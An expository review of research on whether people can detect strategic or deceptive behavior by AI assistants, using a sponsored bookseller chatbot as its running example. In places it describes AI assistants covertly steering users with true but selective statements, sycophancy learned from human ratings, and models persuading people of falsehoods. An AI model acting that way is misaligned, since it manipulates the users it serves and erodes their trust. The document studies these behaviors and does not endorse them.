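# How Well People Detect Strategic Behavior by Non-Human Agents

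## What counts as detection, and how it is measured

People now get advice, shop and negotiate through software that can pursue a goal by influencing them. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that reply fluently to whatever a person types. Some follow company instructions that the user never sees, and some have picked up unintended tendencies in training. Research on how well people notice such influence draws on the psychology of lying, experimental economics and recent experiments with chatbots. These fields often measure different things and call them all detection.

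Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant on a bookseller's website for a novel to read on holiday, and the assistant suggests five. A publisher has paid the bookseller to promote one of them, and the assistant has instructions to do so. Everything it says about the five books is accurate, but it describes the promoted one warmly and at length and connects it to other novels the customer has mentioned. It gives the other four a flat line each and cautions that one of them starts slowly.

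The customer might want to know whether the assistant is a machine, whether it has an aim of its own or its owner's, and whether what it says is misleading. The customer may read at the top of the chat window that it is a machine, but knowing this does little to answer the second question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), shoppers used a chatbot of this kind, and only 22.3% said afterward that they had noticed any steering. Checking the assistant's statements one by one would not expose the sponsor either, because the statements are true.

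Other combinations are just as possible. Someone who believes they are typing to a human salesperson on commission is right about the seller's aim but wrong to think the seller is human. Someone who catches the assistant inventing a literary prize has detected a false statement, but may attribute it to the general unreliability of chatbots and never suspect a sponsor. A wary customer may suspect a sponsor where there is none. An experiment on one of these questions therefore gives no direct answer to the other two.

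### Strategy without a mind

Strategic behavior is action chosen to influence what another party believes or does, in pursuit of a goal that party may not share. The choice need not be conscious, since an instruction or a training process can favor certain replies because of what they get people to do. An assistant that pursues such a goal without telling the user has a hidden agenda, whether the goal came from its operator or from training.

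Most researchers on AI deception avoid the question of consciousness in the same way. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, borrow from biologists who study how animal signals affect their receivers and set aside the sender's intentions. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts sensibly on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition still refers to the sender's beliefs, which makes it awkward to apply to a language model. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a way to define deception through behavior instead. To accept a statement is to act as though it were true, and an algorithm deceives when it leads someone to accept a falsehood that it does not itself act on.

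That also separates a strategy from a mistake. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that a 600-page novel has 200 pages. If the catalog entry is wrong, and the assistant uses the same wrong figure when it sorts books by length, it has made a mistake. If it sorts the book correctly and understates the length only in conversation, where a short book is easier to sell, a mistake doesn't explain the false figure. Chen and colleagues exclude hallucination, a model's production of unfounded content, partly because the system gains nothing from the user's reaction to it. Benefit alone is a weak test, though, since an honest error can favor the owner by luck. A better test is to change the goal by moving the sponsorship to another book. An assistant with a strategy would then make false claims that favor the newly sponsored book, while a mistaken one would keep giving the wrong length for the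 first. The customer can't make this comparison because they see only one conversation.

Not all strategic behavior is deceptive. An assistant that discloses its sponsor and then argues for the sponsor's book is acting strategically without deceiving anyone. Deception also includes more than lying, because true statements and omissions can create a false belief, such as the belief that the assistant compared five novels on their merits.

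### Sensitivity and response bias

The share of deceptive messages that a person catches, called the hit rate, is a poor measure of skill on its own, because someone who suspects everything catches all of them. Signal detection theory therefore also uses the false alarm rate, which is the share of honest messages that the person calls deceptive.

The theory, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set it out, assumes that each message strikes the judge as more or less suspicious and that the judge says "deceptive" when the impression passes some threshold. Deceptive messages seem more suspicious on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written d-prime, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

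d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85% give z values of 1.5 and −0.5, and d-prime is the difference between them, 2. A judge who cannot tell the two kinds of message apart has a d-prime of 0.

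Response bias is the judge's general readiness to say "deceptive" or "honest", which depends on where the threshold sits. One common measure, c, is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed, so a positive value means a lean toward "honest". Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they have become less ready to call an item faulty and not because they see less well, so remedies for failing eyesight would not help them. Conversely, a warning about manipulative chatbots may make people catch more manipulation only by making them suspect everything more.

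The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, which researchers cannot check from simple yes-or-no answers. If the assumption is wrong, d-prime shifts somewhat with response bias.

Many experiments instead show the judge two candidates, say one human and one machine, and ask which is which. No threshold is involved, because the judge only has to compare. As long as the judge does not favor one position in advance, the proportion correct converts directly:

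d-prime = √2 × z(proportion correct)

In a paired test, choosing correctly 75% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity, or d-prime, of 0.95. A judge with the same sensitivity who saw the candidates one at a time, half of them machines, would get at most 68% right, so raw percentages from the two designs are not comparable. A score below 50% in a paired test gives a negative d-prime, which means that judges tended to pick the wrong candidate.

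### How well people judge human lies

The usual benchmark for unaided judgment is Bond and DePaulo's (2006) meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*. It pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting under a minute, and in most studies half the statements were lies. The analysis excluded judges who had training, equipment such as a polygraph, or prior acquaintance with the speaker.

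On average, these judges were right 53.98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61.34% of truths but only 47.55% of lies. If lies are the signal, the hit rate is 47.55% and the false-alarm rate is 100 − 61.34, or 38.66%. The corresponding z-scores are −0.06 and −0.29, and the difference between them, d-prime, is 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d-prime for each sample and report a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. A judge with a d-prime of 0.23 who saw a lie and a truth side by side would pick out the lie about 56% of the time.

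The same rates give a c of 0.17, which means judges leaned toward believing the statements. They called about 57% of them true. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants.

People do better than chance. Relative to how much judges vary, their advantage is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. The advantage is fairly stable from study to study, but too small to rely on in any single case.

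Judges do vary in how suspicious they are. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. This is what we would expect if groups differed in how readily they judged a statement to be a lie. Individuals show a similar pattern. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covering 247 samples, in which a judge's accuracy on some statements hardly predicted accuracy on others. The estimated reliability was 0.13, while researchers usually want about 0.70. Judges were more consistent in how readily they believed people, and speakers were more consistent still in how believable they seemed. Law and colleagues then tested English-speaking students on German speakers they could not understand, and native German speakers on a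 similar task, and found no stable lie-detecting ability in either group. This makes it doubtful that an organization could solve the problem by finding people with a natural gift for detecting lies.

Judges did about as well from written transcripts as from sound or from video with sound, and worst from silent video, at 50.5%. Typed conversation with a machine may therefore put people at less of a disadvantage than one would expect. But judges in these studies were asked about lies, which bears on whether a message is misleading. No study tested anything like the bookseller's assistant, which steers a customer with accurate statements, so a d-prime of 0.23 is at best a rough guide to how well people would detect what it is doing.

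### What a feeling of suspicion is worth

When half of all statements are lies, a verdict of "lie" in these studies is right 55.84% of the time. Outside the laboratory, the proportion of lies may be far lower. Suppose that one message in a thousand is manipulative. A rate of roughly that size is plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. The study measured potential for distortion, not manipulation, so the figure is only a point of reference.

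Give 100,000 such messages to a judge with the hit and false-alarm rates above:

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is suspicious | 48 | 38,621 | 38,669 |
| Judge is not suspicious | 52 | 61,279 | 61,331 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The chance that a message is manipulative is 1 in 1,000 before the judge forms an impression, about 1.2 in 1,000 if the judge feels suspicious, and about 0.9 in 1,000 if the judge feels at ease. Suspicion is therefore very weak evidence of manipulation, and acting on it would produce roughly 800 false accusations for every manipulative message caught. It would take 34 judges independently suspecting the same message to make manipulation more likely than not. Real judges would not be independent, because some honest speakers seem dishonest to everyone.

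Overall accuracy doesn't help here either. The judge in the table is right about 61% of the time, while a person who never suspects anything would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every case.

More accurate tests have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers screening government employees, of whom perhaps one in a thousand is a serious security risk. It measures accuracy as the chance of picking the deceptive member of a pair, so the human judge above would score about 0.56. A test that scored 0.90 and was set to catch 80% of the real risks would flag about 200 innocent people for each real risk it caught. At 0.80 the number rises to 452, according to the appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*. The council thought polygraphs were highly unlikely to reach 0.90 in the field.

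The chance that a message that seems strategic really is depends heavily on how many messages are strategic to begin with. In a shop whose assistant has instructions to sell sponsored books, nearly every recommendation is an attempt to steer the customer. A customer can learn far more from knowing how the shop makes its money than from the tone of any one message.

### Influence, noticing and later reports

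A manipulation can succeed even when the victim notices it. A customer can see that the assistant is pushing a book and buy it anyway, because the book sounds good or because looking further isn't worth the trouble. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book when a warning and labels disclosed the promotion. Choices measure influence, so researchers who want to study noticing have to measure it separately.

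The obvious way to measure detection is to ask people afterward, but this has well-known weaknesses. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, say a good measure of awareness should be reliable (unaffected by the wish to please the experimenter or look clever), relevant (limited to information that bore on the choice), immediate, and sensitive (giving people the same cues they had when they chose). A questionnaire at the end of a shopping session can fall short on most of these. The product descriptions are no longer on the screen, a passing doubt may have faded, and few people like to admit that a chatbot manipulated them. Asking can also overstate detection, because people asked whether an assistant was biased may reasonably guess that it was. Asking during the conversation avoids the problem of forgetting but may itself make people suspicious.

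Relevance is the subtlest of the four. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the one on the far right, and denied that position had affected them. Newell and Shanks point out that people usually look from left to right and may keep the latest pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Someone who decides this way ends up with the pair on the right while judging only quality, and is correct to say so, although many readers took the experiment as proof of unconscious influence. A customer who says "I picked it because it sounded like my kind of book" may likewise be giving an accurate account. The sponsor influenced the choice through the description, and the customer's answer doesn't show whether they wondered why that description was so much warmer than the rest.

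In a reply to Newell and Shanks, Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that research of this kind can only reveal a gap between what people process and what they can report. A "no" on the questionnaire may come from someone who registered nothing, or from someone who felt uneasy but could not say why.

Researchers can partly correct for this by asking the same question of people whose assistant had no sponsor. If 30% of the steered customers and 20% of the others report bias, the d-prime is 0.32, only a little above the figure for human lies. Without the second group, it would seem that nearly a third of the steered customers had detected the steering.

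## Theories of human suspicion and why machines might not trigger it

Whether the bookseller's customer wonders about an oddly warm description depends on what makes people suspicious. Psychologists broadly agree that people believe most of what they hear, but disagree about whether people are always checking to some degree or start only when something seems wrong.

### Checking the speaker and the message

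Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a conflict of interest: listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect on the listener, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Yet people constantly rely on what others tell them, so Sperber and colleagues infer that people adjust their trust, using mental processes that check a message and its source for reasons to doubt. They call these processes epistemic vigilance.

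Most of this checking is light and unconscious. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move freely because they keep half an eye on everyone else's path and pay closer attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive. They propose that listeners work out what a speaker means, provisionally treating the message as worth believing, and at the same time assess whether to believe it. Listeners accept the message if they find no reason to doubt it.

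People doubt some claims because of who makes them. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion, so one might trust a friend about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use the term "motivational vigilance" for tracking a speaker's motives. A speaker's record also matters, even to three-year-olds, who prefer informants who have been right before. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

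Judging every speaker separately on every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

Listeners may also doubt a statement because of its content. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and the listener may notice that one of them conflicts with it. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can simply reject the statement. If the source seems authoritative and the old belief was weak, the listener can correct the belief. A listener who is confident in both the source and the old belief has to revise one of these judgments, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought. This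 check takes little effort because it uses only beliefs that have already come to mind, but for the same reason it misses contradictions with any others.

The bookseller's assistant would pass most of these checks. Its statements are true, so they don't contradict anything the customer knows. It is competent about books, and last month's recommendation may have been good. Only its benevolence is in doubt, and the customer won't question that without thinking about who pays for the recommendations.

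### Believing until something triggers doubt

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people usually do not check for deception at all. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarizes his truth-default theory, which holds that the possibility of deception does not come to mind until something triggers it, such as a visible motive to lie, a strange manner, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this default sensible because most people are honest most of the time.

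Levine's favorite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect these impostors, so Levine puts detection near zero, far below the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for lie judgments. In a lie-detection study, the experimenter triggers suspicion by asking whether someone is lying. People chatting with an automated shopping assistant get no such prompt, so the 54% benchmark probably overstates how well they would detect deception on their own.

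Experimental evidence on motives partly supports Levine. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment, and most of those without background information believed all three statements they read. Information suggesting a motive to lie made people less inclined to believe a statement, unless it was of high quality by the criteria psychologists use to assess testimony. Apparently, people can believe a good enough account even when they know of a motive to lie, and language models can easily produce good accounts.

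Levine reports that suspicion makes people more accurate at judging lies but less accurate at judging truths, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. In signal detection terms, suspicion changes response bias but hardly changes sensitivity. Stel and colleagues found in 2020 that participants in a distrustful frame of mind judged truth-tellers more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this result because the gestures and glances that people wrongly rely on are too weakly related to honesty, in either direction, to produce such large errors.

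Sperber and colleagues object generally to the idea that people trust by default, asking how people who examine a message only when circumstances call for it could recognize those circumstances without already being vigilant. They also dispute an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, whose ideas Levine draws on. Gilbert's team showed people supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with the signal TRUE or FALSE. When the researchers distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false statements as true, as if people believe a statement first and need extra effort to reject it.

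Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. This is good evidence against belief as a fixed first step. But if vigilance varies with the stakes, it will be low in the bookseller's customer, who has little to lose when choosing among five pleasant novels.

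In practice the two theories are closer than they seem, since both predict acceptance when nothing looks wrong. They differ more in how they explain a customer's "no" when a researcher asks about steering. Under Levine's theory, the thought probably never occurred to the customer, while under Sperber and colleagues' theory, the customer may have checked the assistant unconsciously and found no reason to object.

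### Recognizing a sales pitch

Neither theory specifically addresses persuasion through true statements. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, a consumer research paper by Friestad and Wright (1994), comes closer. It describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with advertising and selling. A shopper who has learned that flattery often precedes a sales pitch can hear a compliment as part of the pitch. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, in which the listener comes to take the same words as a tactic.

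A customer could therefore catch the bookseller's assistant without finding a false statement, by recognizing the contrast between one warm description and four flat ones as a way of selling. But people do not always apply what they know. According to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that inferring a persuasion motive depends on how easily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity a person has free. A helpful assistant makes a sales motive less obvious, and a customer absorbed in describing their taste in novels has less attention left to look for one.

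### Why people may be hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that people err mainly by rejecting too much. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he says that receivers have to benefit from communication on average, or they would evolve to ignore it. Chimpanzees generally take no notice when a human points to something hidden. If the ancestors of humans were similar, people started out closed to communication and became more open as they got better at telling good information from bad, rather than starting out gullible and growing skeptical.

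Such a history suggests that people who cannot evaluate a message tend to keep their existing beliefs. Mercier points to the Korean War, when captors starved, beat and lectured prisoners and made almost no lasting converts. He also says that tired or distracted people change their minds less. Even on harmless factual questions, such as the length of the Nile, people typically move only about a third of the way toward a stranger's estimate. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such caution is adaptive, because a sender's interests rarely match the receiver's exactly.

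This is strong evidence against the idea that a clever speaker can make anyone believe anything. It is weaker evidence that people resist being steered between acceptable options, because the failures Mercier describes mostly involve claims that clash with what people already think. If any of five novels might make a good holiday read, a recommendation for one of them need not clash with anything the reader thinks. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's 2020 book agrees that letting a small nudge settle a choice between nearly identical products is not gullible, but notes that this creates opportunities for manipulation. The customer loses little by following the nudge, while a seller who nudges millions of customers can gain a great deal.

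Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about AI persuasion, though he said he knew little about language models. One of his reasons was that a propagandist's main difficulty is getting anyone to pay attention. An assistant has less of this difficulty because the user starts the conversation. Chatbots can also answer individual users' objections at scale, and Mercier accepted that a brilliant author would persuade more readers by answering each one's objections in person.

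Mercier argues that trust ultimately depends on reputation, in that people believe a source that would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. With a chatbot, the reputation at stake is probably that of the company behind it, but a misleading answer may do that company little harm if hardly anyone notices.

### Seeing intentions that are not there

People also attribute intentions to things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening in one side. When asked to write down what happened, all but one of the students described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another.

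Some theorists of religion, including Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, proposed that humans are especially quick to detect agents. In Guthrie's example, a hiker is better off mistaking a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. There is little direct evidence for a dedicated mental mechanism for detecting agents, but the argument that one mistake is worse than the other does not depend on one.

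Martie Haselton and David Buss developed that logic into error management theory in 2000. When two kinds of error have had unequal costs over evolutionary history, they argue, selection should favor a bias toward the cheaper one, even if it produces more errors overall. Let p be the chance that a threat is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the threat as real is the better policy when

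p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If missing a manipulation does as much harm as a false accusation, acting on suspicion is worthwhile only when the probability of manipulation, p, exceeds one half. If a miss does twenty times as much harm, p has to exceed only about 4.8%. For the judge who looked for one manipulative message in a thousand, acting on suspicion would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 800 times as much harm as a false accusation.

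The theory that people lean toward the less harmful mistake can explain why they often see agents where there are none, yet believe most of what agents tell them. Mistaking a boulder for a bear and fleeing wastes a moment, while doubting every speaker means losing useful information and offending friends. The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any bias after the fact unless someone measures the harms independently. It also explains response bias rather than accuracy, since a person who flees from every boulder is no better at telling boulders from bears.

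### A mind without a motive

*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the research, describes the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things as automatic or unintentional. This readiness to see minds may not protect people from scheming machines, because someone can credit a chatbot with a mind and still not suspect it of anything. Heider and Simmel's students, for example, often saw the large triangle as a bully that was after the small one, but they had no reason to think it was after them.

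A task in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* makes the separation clearer. Participants saw a cartoon in which a chatbot received a gift it did not want and told the giver it liked the gift. The researchers asked whether the chatbot had lied and why it had answered as it did. They took any explanation that mentioned a thought, feeling or motivation as a sign that the participant saw a mind in the chatbot. A participant who answered that the chatbot wanted to spare the giver's feelings would be attributing a mind and good intentions to it while recognizing that its statement was false.

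To suspect that a machine is steering them, people have to think it has a goal that concerns their own choices. Most people know what a car salesman wants, but it is harder to see why a chatbot would care which novel someone reads. The sensible answer is that the bookseller cares and the chatbot doesn't, but reaching it requires thinking about someone outside the conversation. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* distinguishes robots that display feelings they may not have from robots that disguise an actual goal or ability. A user can know that an assistant's enthusiasm is not a real feeling and still never ask what purpose it serves.

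### Maynard's argument

Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, has given the most developed argument that language models get past human defenses. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that they could do so without hiding anything, because they really are fluent and helpful and have no personal interest in whether the user believes them. These qualities are informative in a person because they take effort. Speaking fluently about a hard subject usually requires knowledge, and helping someone requires time and attention. A language model produces the same qualities with almost no effort, whether or not its answer is any good. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because they are real but lack the meaning they have in people.

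Listeners can trust a model too much if they judge its fluency as they would a person's. Suppose that 80% of people who know a subject can explain it fluently, and that 20% of people who don't can bluff equally well. A fluent explanation then multiplies the odds that the speaker knows the subject by 80/20, or 4. If a model is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, the correct multiplier is 1. A listener who starts at even odds and applies the human multiplier to the model will be 80% confident when 50% is justified.

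Advertising, like a model's answers, is cheap to produce, but people have learned to discount it. Maynard argues that advertisements are easier to discount because they look cheap, address nobody in particular and come from someone who obviously wants to sell, while a model's answer fits the user's exact question and looks as though it took expertise and care.

One of the four mechanisms Maynard proposes involves processing fluency, or how easy a message is to take in. People tend to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Maynard cites Fazio and colleagues, who found that fluency affects judgments of truth even when people know better, and Nadarevic and Aßfalg, who found that warnings do not remove the effect. These findings are solid, but the experimenters created fluency by repeating statements. Well-edited human prose is also easy to read, and researchers have yet to show that AI text gains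 more credibility than human text of the same quality. Researchers have also tested whether foreign accents, which can make speech harder to follow, reduce credibility.

People may also fail to suspect a machine because it seems both warm and competent. A model's kind words involve none of the sacrifice that a friend makes by helping. A good doctor admits when a question falls outside their specialty, but a model may answer an obscure question in the same assured tone as an easy one. Users may still respond to it as they would to a kindly expert, even when they know it is a machine. Developers can train models to express uncertainty, and Maynard attributes the problem to current design choices rather than to the technology itself.

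People may also rely on AI to evaluate things for them. A user who asks a chatbot whether an argument is sound, or whether to trust a source, is relying on a system that may itself need checking. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a similar point about search in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer. The evidence that relying on chatbots weakens judgment is poor so far. Maynard cites a study by Gerlich of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but acknowledges that people less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

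The last mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters like answers that agree with them. In a 2024 study that Maynard cites, Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. People watch for flatterers, but Maynard suggests that a sycophantic model shows none of the usual signs because it isn't scheming. Its behavior can still be strategic, because training favored agreeable answers for their effect on raters.

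Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed. They use AI more, and rely on it in their thinking until its suggestions feel like their own ideas. They may be confident that they would notice a problem but watch for the wrong one, as when a programmer catches every invented function name but misses the model's influence on which solutions get considered. They may also be better at justifying conclusions they have already reached. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that more numerate people were more politically divided over the same data, apparently because they used their skill selectively. Each of these traits could instead make users less exposed, since heavy users also see more mistakes and may learn from them. If overconfidence is the problem, people who readily doubt their own judgment should do better, which researchers can test by measuring intellectual humility.

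Maynard describes the whole argument as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Maynard opens with a study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, but notes that a short-term change in attitude does not show that anyone's vigilance failed. Maynard expects the effects to weaken when users get a warning, face high stakes, know the subject, compare sources or see clear evidence of errors. The expectation about warnings is hard to reconcile with the claim that fluency works despite warnings. Unless Maynard specifies which warnings should help and by how much, almost any result could seem to fit the hypothesis.

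### When someone behind the machine has a stake

Maynard sets aside intentional manipulation and discusses systems designed to be genuinely helpful. The argument depends on this restriction, because apparent disinterest is an honest feature only if nobody is using the system to pursue an interest. Maynard writes that language models have "no hidden agendas", but concedes that the organizations deploying them may have interests. In the shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, somebody other than the model stood to gain from a sale, so the assistant's neutral manner gave a false impression of the service as a whole.

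An operator's stake could make the problem worse than Maynard suggests, because users see the same friendly, neutral manner whether or not there is a sponsor, and an operator can exploit whatever trust honest assistants have earned.

People could defend themselves against an assistant's influence by asking who is behind it, just as readers know to ask who printed a leaflet, even though the leaflet itself has no interests. Shoppers know that stores want to sell them things, and they may apply that experience to an assistant that carries a store's name. Maynard's account seems more plausible for general-purpose assistants, where people have fewer obvious reasons to suspect a sale. Researchers could test this by giving people the same assistant, designed to steer their choices, under a retailer's brand and under a neutral one.

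### Relearning suspicion

Perhaps people haven't had time to adjust to machines. Children are not born suspicious of commercials, and Maynard notes that people learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century. If much of vigilance is learned, people could also learn how much weight to give fluency when it comes from a machine. Stafford similarly argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people would come to trust models less if the models became unreliable.

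Learning requires feedback. A user who follows a chatbot's directions to a restaurant that closed years ago discovers the mistake immediately. A customer who enjoys a sponsored novel the chatbot recommended never learns that another book would have suited them better. People may therefore become good at spotting invented facts but remain poor at noticing when they are being steered, and their success with facts could make them overconfident.

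People can rely on institutions for some of what they need to know. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* examines social systems, such as the newspaper press, whose function is to give audiences testimony reliable enough to act on. A newspaper or regulator can compare thousands of an assistant's recommendations and find a pattern that no single customer could see. That would help protect customers, but it is little evidence of whether they can notice anything unaided.

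### Three rival predictions

These theories predict different outcomes when a machine tries to mislead someone. If people treat machines as outsiders whose interests may differ from their own, knowing that the speaker is a machine should make them better at telling deceptive statements from honest ones, not just more suspicious.

If Maynard is right, people should fail to become suspicious when a machine is fluent, helpful and seems to have nothing to gain. They should miss more deception from a polished model than from a clumsy one making the same claims, and telling them the speaker is a machine should make little difference. They may even say they distrust AI in general while accepting the particular answer it gives them.

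Mercier, by contrast, emphasizes plausibility and argument, and Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises ignoring a speaker's manner and examining what they say in context. Both suggest that detection depends mainly on whether the message conflicts with something the person knows or can look up, and that who is speaking matters little. This fits a study of nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, in which conversations with a language model weakened false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a machine. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can also argue people into false beliefs, so people who judge a message by its content can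 still be misled by a convincing argument. Steering that uses only true statements should be even harder to detect this way. The bookseller's customer would then miss the sponsor even if a human clerk had written all five descriptions.

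## Whether suspicion of outsiders improves judgment

Suspicion of machines protects people only if it makes them doubt deceptive statements more than honest ones. Whether suspicion of outsiders works this way is easier to study in humans first, because psychologists have long measured how accurately people judge human lies. Out-group suspicion is lower trust in someone because they seem to belong to another group. Foreign accents are convenient for studying this suspicion because they mark a speaker as an outsider within a few words.

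### Judging people who speak a second language

Border officers and police often have to decide whether someone speaking a second language is lying. Wylie, Pena, Miller and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on such decisions in *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers*, and found only 11 studies that met their criteria among the 1,885 records they screened. In most of these studies, judges tended to think that non-native speakers were lying and native speakers were telling the truth. In four samples, judges could distinguish non-native speakers' lies from truths better than chance. Results differ across studies on whether judges do this better or worse with non-native speakers than with native speakers.

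Greater suspicion is easily mistaken for better detection because it catches more liars. A hypothetical border officer with the average hit and false-alarm rates from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, interviewing 100 liars and 100 honest travelers, would catch 48 of the liars and wrongly accuse 39 of the honest travelers. Suppose the officer leaned toward "lie" with foreigners as strongly as toward "truth" with everyone else, but was no better at telling liars from honest people. The signal detection measure of bias, c, would change from 0.17 to −0.17, while the measure of sensitivity, d-prime, would stay at 0.23. Among 100 foreign liars and 100 honest foreigners, the officer would catch 61 liars but wrongly accuse 52 honest people, making 91 mistakes in total, the same number as before.

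The officer could get almost the same result by judging people as before, then accusing a random quarter of those they would otherwise have let through. That would catch 61 liars and produce 54 false accusations.

Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, tested something close to this case. They interviewed 52 people at a mock border control, where some gave their real identity and others gave a false one supplied by the researchers. Then 128 British students each judged 12 of the interviews, half of them lies. The average d-prime was 0.21 with native speakers, close to Bond and DePaulo's average, and −0.20 with non-native speakers, no better than guessing and if anything slightly worse. The judges gave the benefit of the doubt to native speakers but not to non-native speakers, though they didn't lean toward "lie" with non-native speakers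 either.

Hearing the accent seems to have misled the judges. Those who read transcripts or watched silent video did about as well with non-native speakers as with native speakers. Judges who could hear non-native speakers had an average d-prime of about −0.5, which means they tended to believe the liars and doubt the honest people. All the versions came from the same interviews, so the wording of the answers can't explain the difference.

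One possible reason is that second-language speakers behave the way many people think liars behave. Akehurst and colleagues note that laypeople and professionals expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, which anxious second-language speakers also do. Such speakers may also give less information and use simpler sentences, according to *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, and judges can mistake this for evasion.

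Other experiments have found the opposite. *The Ability to Detect False Statements* (Evans, Pimentel and colleagues, 2017) found that judges were best at telling truths from lies when the speakers had the least English, and did worse than chance with fluent speakers. Judges were also less inclined to believe the weakest speakers, so greater suspicion did coincide with better detection. But Evans and colleagues note that lying may be especially hard in a language one speaks poorly. If that explains the result, judges did better because these liars showed more signs of lying, not because foreignness made the judges more attentive. A language model does not become less fluent when it says something false, so judges would not have this advantage with one.

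In a thesis, Solodukhin also compared speakers at four levels of English, from beginner to native, and found that judges did worst with beginners. Judges were more accurate with native speakers in Da Silva and Leach's *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers* (2013), and again in *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non‐native Speakers' Deception*, where 284 people watched speakers lie or tell the truth about cheating on a test. The latter paper suggests that people detect lies better when speech is easy to follow. That complicates Maynard's worry about fluent machines, because fluency may make a speaker more believable but also give the listener more evidence to judge by.

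These contradictions may come partly from differences among the speakers. Each experiment used a few dozen speakers at most, and people differ a good deal in how honest they seem, so a handful of honest speakers who seem dishonest can reverse a result. Law and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their own study, in which English speakers judging German speakers scored below chance.

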